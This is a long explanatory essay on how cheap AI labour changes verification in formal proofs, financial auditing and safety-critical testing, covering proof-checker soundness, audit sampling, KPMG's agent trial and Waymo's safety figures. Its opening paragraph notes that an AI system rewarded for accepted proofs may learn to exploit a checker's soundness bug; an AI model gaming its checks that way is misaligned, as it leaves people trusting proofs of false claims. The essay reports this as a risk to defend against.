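The checker itself can be wrong. In 2026, Lean's developers dealt with a soundness bug, a flaw that can let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Such a flaw matters more with AI than with human authors, because an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs may learn to exploit it. One defence is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people. Anthropic checked Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with Lean and two external checkers. One of the external checkers, comparator, also confirmed that Claude had proved Mathlib's statement of the theorem and not a convenient variant.

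People can also add their own assumptions, called axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. If a set of axioms contains a contradiction, any statement can be proved from it. The Ethereum Foundation describes a set of Lean proofs about a RISC-V system that relies on four explicit axioms. One is that a particular channel between a simulated machine and its host is switched off. That seems reasonable, but somebody has to check the real system. The Fermat proof needed only Lean's three standard axioms.

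Every program also runs on top of other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs. The proof about zlib was still valid, but it didn't cover the runtime, and an attacker can exploit a bug in either layer.

Anthropic and Theorem reduced this problem by proving theorems about the finished machine code. They didn't have to trust the compiler or model the C language, but they still had to trust their models of the RISC-V processor and of Linux. Those models cover only programs that run a single thread and don't load shared libraries while running, and most computers don't use RISC-V. By the end of October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) had presented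 a similar proof for x86, the design used in most PCs and servers, which is much harder to model.

These restrictions are mostly budget limits, since more work can produce models of more processors and of multithreaded programs. A good model can also be reused for thousands of programs, whereas each program needs its own specification. However, the model's equations don't include manufacturing defects or overheated memory cells, so only tests on real hardware can reveal whether the actual chip has these faults.

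### Whether people can check what "verified" means

Keles argues that formal verification is harder to check than testing. A tester who finds a bug can show it to anyone. Someone who claims that a program is correct for all inputs asks others to trust a set of definitions and models, and one mistake in any of them can make the claim worthless. Reviewers therefore still have to check the definitions and models, though not the proofs themselves.

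In the past, people relied largely on researchers' reputations. When researchers announced they had verified seL4 or CompCert, others assumed they hadn't spent years proving something trivial. Experts reviewed the work, people built on it, and they still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, while the number of experts who can review it has not kept up. The STOC reviewers faced the same problem in a larger field. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they took on trust.

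The objection is right about the label, but it doesn't follow that people are worse off. They have far less to read. In Succinct's case that was a thousand lines of statements instead of a whole paper's arguments, and the 600,000 lines of a typical Anthropic proof require essentially no manual review. Statements can also be tested, as Andrews and Zhang's copies of Python were. A failed attempt at a proof can expose a mistake in the specification as well as in the program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's own tools and got 16 sets of fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this a very good way to find bugs, though it doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

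Keles's argument is stronger for requirements that nobody knows how to formalise. He compares a program to a car. The engine is like a database, because engineers can specify exactly what it has to do. The seat is like a user interface, which is designed from guidelines, customers' wishes and taste rather than a formula. One can prove that every button responds within a tenth of a second, but not that the screen is pleasant to use. The same logical limit applies to the planning rule that a house must be "in keeping with the neighbourhood".

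Many security requirements go beyond not crashing. A messaging service could be proved never to crash and still show users each other's private messages. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. If somebody wrote down the rule about private messages, an AI system could try to prove that the program follows it. The difficulty is thinking of all such rules beforehand. Cheap labour helps, because AI can read the documentation and suggest rules, but no test shows when the list is complete.

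### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. People sometimes object that computer science has proved verification impossible, and they usually mean this theorem.

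No procedure can determine for every program whether it ever crashes. This follows from Turing's result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop. Suppose a procedure could always detect crashes. To find out whether some program P stops, someone could build a new program that runs P, intercepts any crash inside it, and then crashes deliberately once P has finished. The new program crashes exactly when P stops, so the crash detector would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

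The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular program never crashes, as Claude did for 239 programs. A procedure can also give correct answers for most programs people write and answer "don't know" for the rest. Developers don't have to deal with arbitrary programs either, because if a proof turns out to be too hard, they can rewrite the program to make the proof easier.

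Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a real computer, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with fixed memory has finitely many states, so in principle one could run the program until it stops or returns to an earlier state. But even a few kilobytes of memory allow far too many states for this to be practical, however cheap computing becomes. A proof can still help because it covers all the states together.

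A related limit applies to individual programs. If a proof assistant's axioms are consistent and a computer can list them, some programs never stop but can't be proved from those axioms to run forever. Otherwise, one could settle Turing's problem by running a program while searching for a proof that it never stops, until either the program stopped or the proof turned up (assuming that the axioms prove only true statements about programs). Ordinary software is unlikely to run into this limit, because its authors generally have some reason to think it works. But a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the program is faulty, and no amount of labour can guarantee that the search will end.

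### Proofs about AI systems

The hardest systems to verify are those whose behaviour nobody designed step by step, such as AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a framework for getting guarantees about AI. It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. As in a proof assistant, an untrusted system does the difficult work and a simpler one checks it.

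Andrew Dickson objected the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols and not about the world. Suppose a proof shows that an AI system controlling a chemical plant always keeps the pressure below a limit. The proof covers only the pressure in the equations, so if they assume a sound valve and the real one has corroded, the tank can burst even though the proof contains no error. Dickson also argued that many of the dangers people worry about most involve living things or whole societies, and that nobody has precise enough models of these or could measure their starting conditions precisely enough. For a physical device, somebody must also inspect the device to know that the certificate describes it.

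Dalrymple and colleagues offer guarantees relative to a model of the world, not certainty about the world itself. The model can include uncertainty, so a proof might put an upper bound on the probability of an accident. This answers part of the objection, but the bound is only as good as the model. The proofs of 2026 make the verifier's work cheaper, but they don't settle the dispute, because Dickson's main doubts were about the world model. AI can supply the labour to build a model of a plant, but finding out whether the model is accurate takes measurements.

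Writing the specification is just as difficult. Researchers can prove that a small image classifier gives the same answer when a picture changes slightly, because "slightly" has a simple definition. No comparable definition exists for "harmful advice" or "acting in the user's interest". Anyone trying to prove such things about a language model would need one before they could start on the model's billions of parameters.

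For now, proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around AI systems and for the software that AI might attack. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* claims that formal methods can reduce the short-term danger from AI-assisted hacking, not that they solve AI safety in general. It recommends starting with the systems people depend on for banking, energy and private messages, and advises against simply paying for AI to mass-produce verified replacements for popular open-source programs.

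## Financial audits: from samples to complete records

A company's accounts describe its cash, stock, debts and customers, and they can be internally consistent even if some of these don't exist. Most of the underlying records are now digital, so an AI system can read all of them, where auditors used to read a small sample. Reading every record detects some kinds of fault much better than sampling does, but it is no better at detecting others.

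### What an auditor promises

Suppose a wholesaler has annual sales of £500 million, a pre-tax profit of £40 million and a million sales records. Its auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement. The opinion carries reasonable assurance, meaning the auditor is highly confident but not certain. A misstatement is material if it could plausibly change what investors, lenders or other readers decide. To set this threshold, auditors often start from 5% of pre-tax profit, here £2 million, and adjust it to the circumstances.

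An auditor who overlooks a £50,000 mistake in the wholesaler's sales has therefore usually kept the promise. But a mistake of that size can matter a great deal if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a payment to a director.

With cheaper labour, the auditor could look for errors as small as £200,000 instead of £2 million. That is worth doing only if somebody would act differently on learning of such an error, or if small errors are a sign of something worse. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, because checking more records doesn't determine which errors matter to the people who read the accounts.

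### How many records to check

Suppose a share p of the sales records contains an error, and the auditor picks n records at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the auditor has to get this down to 0.05, which takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

records, rounded up. The table adds the cost, assuming that an accountant on £60 an hour needs half an hour per record.

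| Share of records with an error | Errors in a million records | Records to check | Cost at £30 each | Cost at £0.30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | £1,770 | £18 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | £8,970 | £90 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | £89,850 | £899 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | £898,680 | £8,987 |
| Checking every record | any number | 1,000,000 | £30 million | £300,000 |

The required sample is roughly 3/p, so errors ten times rarer need a sample ten times larger. The size of the ledger hardly matters. A sample of 299 works about as well for a hundred million records as for one million, so sampling was very good value when labour was expensive. Looking for errors as rare as one in 10,000 was too expensive at £30 per record, but at £0.30 it costs what looking for 1% errors used to cost.

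Sampling records at random is a poor way to find a single large fraud. If one of the million records is fake, the auditor has to check 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. Auditors therefore often sample pounds instead of records. Each of the wholesaler's 500 million pounds of sales has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the record that the chosen pound belongs to. A fake sale of £5 million makes up 1% of the pounds, so 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. Fake sales adding up to the £2 million threshold require 748 draws for the same chance. In practice auditors often check far fewer, because they also rely on the company's internal controls and on other tests.

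As with the fire seals, more checks are needed when some faults are overlooked. An auditor who notices only half of the faults has to check 598 records instead of 299 in the 1% case.

### Reading every record

Some faults are visible only to somebody who sees all the records at once. Two payments of the same invoice may each look fine alone. So may a run of invoices that skips a number, or a clerk who only ever makes entries late on the last night of the quarter. Software could detect such patterns long before AI agents arrived. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), studied the country's six largest audit firms in 2024. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), firms had routinely used data analysis on journal entries and revenue for several years, and were beginning to use machine learning that can search the complete set for unusual transactions. (Journal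 entries are postings to the ledger, including the adjustments that staff make by hand.)

Cath Burnet, head of audit at the accounting firm KPMG in the UK, says testing all the data gives "quite a different level of assurance". She compares it to stretching a net across a whole river instead of dipping one in (Ingham, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, 2026). However, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that a procedure covering every item may be less conclusive about each one than traditional testing.

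To test one of the wholesaler's sales thoroughly, an accountant might compare the customer's order, the signed delivery note and the payment on the bank statement. A program that reads a million ledger entries may check only that the price and date look normal. Suppose 100 of the million sales are fakes with ordinary invoices but no delivery. The program would find none of them. The accountant would recognise any fake they tested, but a sample of 299 sales has only a 3% chance of including any. When labour is cheap, auditors can apply the thorough test to every sale, provided that the delivery notes and bank statements are available digitally.

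Even then, the auditor is comparing documents with other documents. Someone who invents a sale can also invent a delivery note, so a complete and consistent ledger can be entirely false. Reading the whole ledger also doesn't directly reveal what the company left out. If the wholesaler's directors borrowed £10 million and never recorded the loan, all million sales records could still be correct.

### A thousand alarms

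Software that wrongly flags 0.1% of sound records produces about 1,000 false alarms when it checks a million records, but fewer than one, on average, in a sample of 299. Auditing standards treat false alarms as a minor risk, which is more reasonable for the sample than for the full set.

Suppose 100 of the million records are wrong and the software finds 90 of them. The auditor gets about 1,090 alarms, of which eleven in twelve are false. Checking them at half an hour each takes 545 hours and costs £32,700 at the old wage, more than three times the cost of the 299-item sample. Real errors would outnumber false alarms only if the software wrongly flagged fewer than one in 11,000 correct records.

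The auditor can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses more real errors. A second AI system could also review the alarms. If it dismisses 95% of the false ones and 10% of the real ones, 50 false and 81 real alarms remain. A person can check these 131 alarms in less than two weeks, but the audit then misses 19 errors instead of 10. Grouping alarms by cause also helps, because one wrongly entered discount can set off hundreds of them.

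However, the records often don't explain why an entry looks unusual. An entry made at three on a Sunday morning looks suspicious until a warehouse manager explains that the annual stock count ran late. The auditor has to ask the manager, then find stronger evidence than the manager's word to support the answer. Using AI to read the records doesn't make either step much cheaper, and the first takes up the time of the company's staff, who, like curl's maintainers, receive more questions when questions take less work to produce.

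### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard, a German payments company, was one of the 30 companies in the country's main stock index. In June 2020, its auditor EY refused to approve the accounts for 2019 because it couldn't confirm €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. The money was supposedly in trustee accounts at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard wasn't a customer and that the documents showing the deposits were false. Wirecard then admitted that the cash probably didn't exist, and filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

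A reply from the banks settled the matter. Checking the company's own files would not have, because they contained documents that supported the balances. Auditors call this kind of reply external confirmation. The auditor chooses the address, sends the question and receives the answer directly, so nobody at the company can intercept or rewrite it. According to the Financial Times, EY had for several years failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly about large balances that Wirecard said it held there, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

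Cheaper labour would not have made much difference at Wirecard, because asking a bank about an account takes very little labour. AI might have helped by flagging that a payments business had no obvious reason to keep so much cash with a trustee in Manila, or that the documents looked odd. The auditor would then know where to ask, but would still need the bank's answer. This is an evidence limit, although an auditor who insisted on the evidence could have got it.

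Cheap labour would make it easier for auditors to send confirmation requests to all of the wholesaler's customers as well as its banks. But customers gain nothing from looking up what they owe and replying, so some would ignore the request and others would agree without checking. A customer who is part of the fraud would confirm a fake sale. Forged documents are also becoming cheaper to produce, which makes evidence from outside the company more valuable.

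### What earlier technology and cheaper staff did

The best-known statistical evidence on AI in auditing predates AI agents. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk (2022) used more than 310,000 résumés from the 36 largest audit firms to work out how many AI specialists each firm employed. They compared changes in this number with changes in the firms' audits. They measured audit quality by restatements, which are corrections a company has to make to accounts it has already published.

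An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's recent AI investment (a typical difference between firms) was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood of a restatement and a 0.9% drop in fees. Accounting staff numbers were 3.6% lower after three years and 7.1% lower after four. The 17 audit partners the team interviewed said quality was the main reason for using AI, ahead of efficiency.

These results suggest that firms can cut staff without making audits worse, but the firms that invested in AI may also have improved in other ways. Restatements are an incomplete measure of audit quality because they include only errors that somebody later found. By this measure, the audit of Wirecard's 2018 accounts would have counted as a success until 2020. The AI of that period mostly sorted transactions and predicted which were unusual. It couldn't read a contract and decide what to ask about it, so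 we can't infer much about what agents will do from the size of these effects.

Audit firms have also tried cheaper labour directly, by sending work to lower-paid staff in countries such as India. This is in some ways a better comparison than early AI, because an offshore accountant can read a contract. However, the effect on quality is hard to determine. Firms mostly send routine tasks abroad and keep the difficult judgements at home, so audits with a lot of offshore work are likely to differ from other audits to begin with. Audit reports also don't normally disclose how many hours offshore staff worked. Firms spend part of what they save on wages on explaining the task and reviewing the result.

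Offshoring probably creates the same "missing junior loop" that Catalini and colleagues expect from AI, because firms now send abroad the routine tasks on which US juniors traditionally learned the trade. Daugherty, Dickins and Fennema (2012), in *Offshoring Tax and Audit Procedures*, considered what offshoring means for the education of US accountants.

### KPMG's hundred agents

In 2026, KPMG had more than 100 AI agents audit an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London, while its accountants carried out the normal audit. Auditors had used AI for single tasks before, but not throughout a major UK audit, according to *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026). The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. A team that included two partners and junior accountants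 built the system in four months.

Burnet said that the agents' audit agreed with the normal one "in most cases". In some areas the agents went deeper and asked better questions. But people still had to do a good deal:

- They set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company.
- They supplied material from previous audits, so the agents started with much of what earlier auditors had learned.
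- They reviewed the work throughout and signed off the results, as Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reports.
- An auditor stepped in when an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

KPMG did not rely on the AI agents when it formally approved the accounts, according to Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*. KPMG plans to repeat the trial on up to 20 larger audits, and its rival PwC has run similar tests.

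KPMG itself reported these results, and it built the system and hopes to use it. Agreement with the normal audit is also a weaker test than it may seem, because an error that both audits missed would count as agreement. Where they disagreed, somebody at KPMG presumably decided which was right. An audit firm could avoid this problem as DARPA did, by planting faults such as fake sales, unrecorded debts and forged delivery notes in copies of a client's records, then counting both teams' misses and false alarms.

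Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for AI to work on a large scale. A company may have bought three others, each with its own accounting system and its own codes for the same customer. Matching the records is tedious but ordinary desk work, so the obstacle is mostly budget, and AI may be able to do much of it. But matching can't recover paper records that the company threw away.

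### Who gets the savings

The law requires most large companies to have one audit a year, so they don't buy more audits when audits get cheaper, though they might run more software tests if those got cheaper. An audit firm that saves £200,000 on the wholesaler's audit can keep the money, charge less or test more.

Fedyk and colleagues' estimates suggest that clients got some of the savings from early AI, though fees fell by much less than staff numbers eventually did. Since then, there has been little sign that prices have fallen generally. Hood (2026), in *Audit*, reports that fees are higher, clients are fewer, and the four largest firms still collect most of the fees. Higher fees don't prove that firms are keeping the savings, because wages and the amount of required work may have risen too, and average fees go up when small clients drop out. But because only a few firms can audit the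 largest companies, competition may not force them to pass on much of the savings.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that KPMG International, which coordinates the firm's worldwide network, had pressed its own auditor, Grant Thornton, for a lower fee, arguing that AI should be making the work cheaper. It threatened to find another auditor. The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000. When reporters asked about KPMG's own clients later that year, the firm acknowledged that AI could save time but declined to say whether they would pay less.

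A single bargain over a small audit isn't much evidence of how far costs have fallen. KPMG also knew better than most clients what AI can do and was willing to leave its auditor, and an ordinary company may have neither advantage. Audit firms can also reply that AI is expensive to build. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), the FRC expects that fees will have to balance the gains in efficiency against the investment behind them.

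Other firms emphasise thoroughness over price. Cohn (2026) reports in *EY leverages AI for audit* that EY has been using more AI to make its audits more thorough. Investors rely on the audit, so they might prefer a more thorough one to a lower fee, whereas the company's managers may prefer the lower fee. But although investors can read the fee in the annual report, they can't see how thorough the audit was.

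### Whether anyone measures the quality

In 2024, none of the six large audit firms in the FRC's review formally measured how its automated tools, including those with AI, affected the quality of audits. The firms were Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars (Accountancy Age, *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality*, 2025). They counted how many teams used the more popular tools, but typically to manage software licences. One firm had targets for use, which could be met whether or not the tools found anything.

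All six firms tested their tools before releasing them, including by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. These tests show whether a tool works as designed, but not whether audits that use it miss fewer errors. Only two firms recorded a tool's limitations in the documents they used to approve it, while others left this to training material. The generative AI in use at the time was mainly chatbots and other productivity aids. By July 2026, some firms were using generative AI to carry out audit procedures, so the findings from 2024 don't show how well firms monitor the newer systems.

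Quality is hard to measure partly because serious failures are rare and may take years to come to light, by which time the firm has replaced the software. The FRC's inspectors instead read the files of finished audits and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence. They did this for 116 audits in 2025–26.

Inspectors often found faults in areas where reading every record doesn't help much. They found problems in 49% of inspections that covered impairment, compared with 24% for revenue. Impairment means that an asset is worth less than the accounts show. If the wholesaler paid £80 million for a competitor, its auditor has to judge whether the acquired business will still earn enough to justify that value. The most common problem was that auditors hadn't adequately evaluated and challenged managers' assumptions.

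AI could reduce this problem. It can compare the managers' forecast with their last ten, look up what happened to similar businesses and draft the awkward questions. If KPMG's agents do produce better questions, they would be most useful here. To the extent that AI helps, auditors have been limited by their budgets. But nobody can check the forecast itself until the years it covers have passed, and two careful auditors may accept different figures today.

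The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes its March 2026 guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. The guidance deals with three ways AI can damage an audit. The output may be wrong, the auditor may misuse a correct output, or the firm's method may fall short of auditing standards even when everybody follows it. For example, an auditor might misuse a correct summary of the leases in a set of contracts by treating it as a summary of the whole contracts, and so overlook a promise to pay damages.

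Two invented cases in the guidance show how much labour savings can vary. In the first, AI summarises the minutes of board meetings. This may help the auditor notice more, but the auditor must still read all the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. The firm considered building a more complicated system that might make this reading unnecessary, but doubted that current models were consistent enough.

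In the second case, AI reads all of a company's sales contracts and scores each one for the risk that the company has recorded the revenue wrongly. It looks for terms such as refunds and bonuses, and assesses harder questions such as when control of the goods passes to the customer. Contracts above a certain score go to an auditor for full testing. Nobody reviews the other scores one by one, so the audit firm has to rely on the tool's performance in earlier tests. Reading every contract helps choose a better sample, but a person still does the conclusive work. Lowering the threshold sends more contracts to the auditor, which catches more errors but takes more hours.

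The guidance lets a firm accept a greater risk of faulty output from the tool if the new procedure, faults included, still leaves a smaller chance of a wrong opinion than the old one. This is a sensible standard, because tired people also miss things when they read contracts. To apply it precisely, a firm needs to know how often its own accountants miss errors as well as how often the AI does.

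## Safety assurance for systems that must almost never fail

Accountants miss errors fairly often, so an audit firm can measure their miss rate by planting errors and counting how many they miss. The software that flies an airliner may have a target of less than one disastrous failure in 100,000 years of flying. Watching it for a year without seeing a failure tells a tester very little about whether it meets that target, however little the watching costs.

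### The rule of three

Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown system has worked in all of n tests, and an engineer wants to know how often it might still fail. This is the auditor's sampling problem in reverse, with the number of tests known and the failure rate unknown. The highest failure rate p compatible with the tests, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make a perfect record only 5% likely:

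(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

The second line follows because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 successful tests, the engineer can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to establish that.

The rule also applies to operating time. If the failure rate is constant, T hours without a failure support a rate of at most 3/T per hour. Civil aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

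The target is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

They also give a more intuitive version of the rule. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million.

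### What more testing can buy

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made similar calculations for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

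Finding and fixing bugs during the test doesn't shorten it enough. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first bugs, and assumed that this rate of improvement would continue. The program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years because the easy bugs turn up first, much as they do in fuzzing.

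Some systems are much easier to test because they receive inputs less often. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so a test at normal speed has no idle time to skip. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try each input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. They warn that systems with less frequent inputs usually need more time per input, so the 1.3-year figure is optimistic.

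Cheap computing has changed these sums, because a million simulated copies of a flight computer could run for a combined three billion hours in 125 days. Revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that testers could now simulate very long tests. But they thought this moved the doubt to whether the simulated surroundings are realistic and whether the program that checks the results can detect errors. Longer testing can make up for failures that this program misses at random, but not for a kind of failure that it always misses.

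The apparent limit on evidence in 1993 was therefore partly a limit on computing budgets. The rest of that limit remains, because simulated flights are evidence about real flights only to the extent that someone has compared the two.

Regulators have mostly worked around the problem. The aviation standard of the time, DO-178, described good practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors, because its writers didn't trust any method of estimating them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such extreme reliability. Good practice presumably makes software better, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had collected evidence of how much.

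### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars have a less demanding target because human drivers crash quite often. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the rule of three to calculate that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

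That is the best case. If the cars do kill people, but 20% fewer than human drivers do, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same 100 cars about 500 years.

By June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same parts of the same cities, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Its cars had about three of these serious crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

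These differences are too large to be chance, but their size depends on how human crashes are counted. Waymo has to report every injury crash, whereas people don't report about a third of theirs to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The serious-injury figure isn't adjusted this way. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute that American insurers fund, also reports a large reduction, with 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's figures cover only ordinary streets, because the company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a comparison.

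Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it hasn't driven far enough for one. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. The cars would need about 435 million miles with one death, or about 580 million with two, to show that they are no worse than human drivers.

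Deaths count regardless of fault, because the statistics for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was blameless. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a crash in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. A fair comparison has to include such deaths for both Waymo and human drivers, or for neither.

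However, Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles applies to a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers. If Waymo's cars cause 80% fewer deaths, 580 million miles would give the company about an 87% chance of showing that they beat the national rate. At five million miles a week, it would reach that total in a little over a year. The drop in serious injuries already makes fewer deaths likely, because many of the same kinds of crash cause both, but it can't rule out a rare fault that kills people without injuring many others first.

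Labour costs matter little when testing whether self-driving cars are safe. Driving enough miles costs money, but it also takes time and has to happen on public roads, so most of the evidence about deaths arrives after people have started riding in the cars.

### Every update starts a new test

The 271.3 million miles were driven by many versions of the software. Pooling them measures the service's record so far, which is what Waymo set out to do, but the next passenger will ride with the latest version. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman objects that estimates of the miles needed assume that updates never introduce a new defect. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about repairs in general. A bad repair can do any amount of harm, and they saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

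How much of the old record still applies to a new version depends on what the programmers changed, and nobody has a good way to measure how much does. In the worst case, none of the old miles count. The table gives the number of miles the new version would then have to drive without a crash of the given type to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The first two crash rates are Waymo's local figures for human drivers, and the third is the national figure. The last column assumes five million miles of driving a week.

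| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about a day |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | about a year |

In practice, the time in the first row would be longer, because Waymo's cars have some injury crashes. People would still notice within days if an update made the cars drive as badly as human drivers, but an update that only made rare deaths more common could be replaced by a newer one before anyone noticed the problem.

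Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a software update may not fix a safety problem. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop arms to let children on or off. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped buses in Austin at least 19 times in one school year. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars to update their software, but the school district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that in the first of these a remote worker had answered "No" to a prompt from the car, which then drove past the bus. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the same bus. Nobody crashed, so the incident doesn't appear in crash statistics.

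### Evidence from other places

If testing the whole system takes too long, engineers need other evidence that it is safe. AI makes nearly all the work of gathering that evidence cheaper, but each method relies on some assumption about the real world that somebody has to check.

Simulation is the most obvious way to get more evidence of safety. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. One such study can cover more fatal situations than the cars would meet in many millions of miles. AI can write thousands more scenarios, vary the rain and traffic, and review the results.

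But the simulated pedestrians, tyres and cameras have to behave like real ones. Engineers can check this by comparing predictions with what happens on the road, but the check works much less well for rare events than for common ones. Some predictions have no outcome to compare them with. After one of its cars hit a pedestrian, Waymo used a computer model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the same person at about 14 miles per hour. The estimate may be right, but nobody can repeat the accident with a human driver to check it.

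A simulator also contains only the situations that somebody put into it. Suppose that 10% of deaths with human drivers happen in situations missing from the simulator. A car that is perfect in the simulator but ten times as dangerous as a person in the missing situations would kill as many people as human drivers do. AI may think of more situations than a team of engineers would, but it cannot confirm that the list is complete.

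Another approach is to test the parts and calculate the reliability of the whole. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Testers can check the figure for each sensor in a few years, or sooner by testing many sensors at once. But the calculation is wrong if the failures are related. Physical separation makes it reasonable to assume that failures caused by wear are unrelated, but not design faults, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

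Butler and Finelli show how misleading it can be to assume that versions of a program fail independently. Suppose a system uses three versions and fails when two of them fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who concluded that the versions were independent would then claim about one system failure in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too optimistic. AI could write twenty versions for the price of one, but measuring how often they fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

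Engineers can also draw on past experience. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced n successful systems out of n. Someone with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next system will succeed is 92%, which is far too low for a flight-control system. The estimate also holds only if the new system is like the old ones and the old ones were successful, which nobody knows when reliability targets are extreme. Companies have decades of incident reports and repair logs that no one has had time to compare. Cheap AI labour could read them and work out which kinds of project went wrong, though it can't recover incidents that nobody wrote down.

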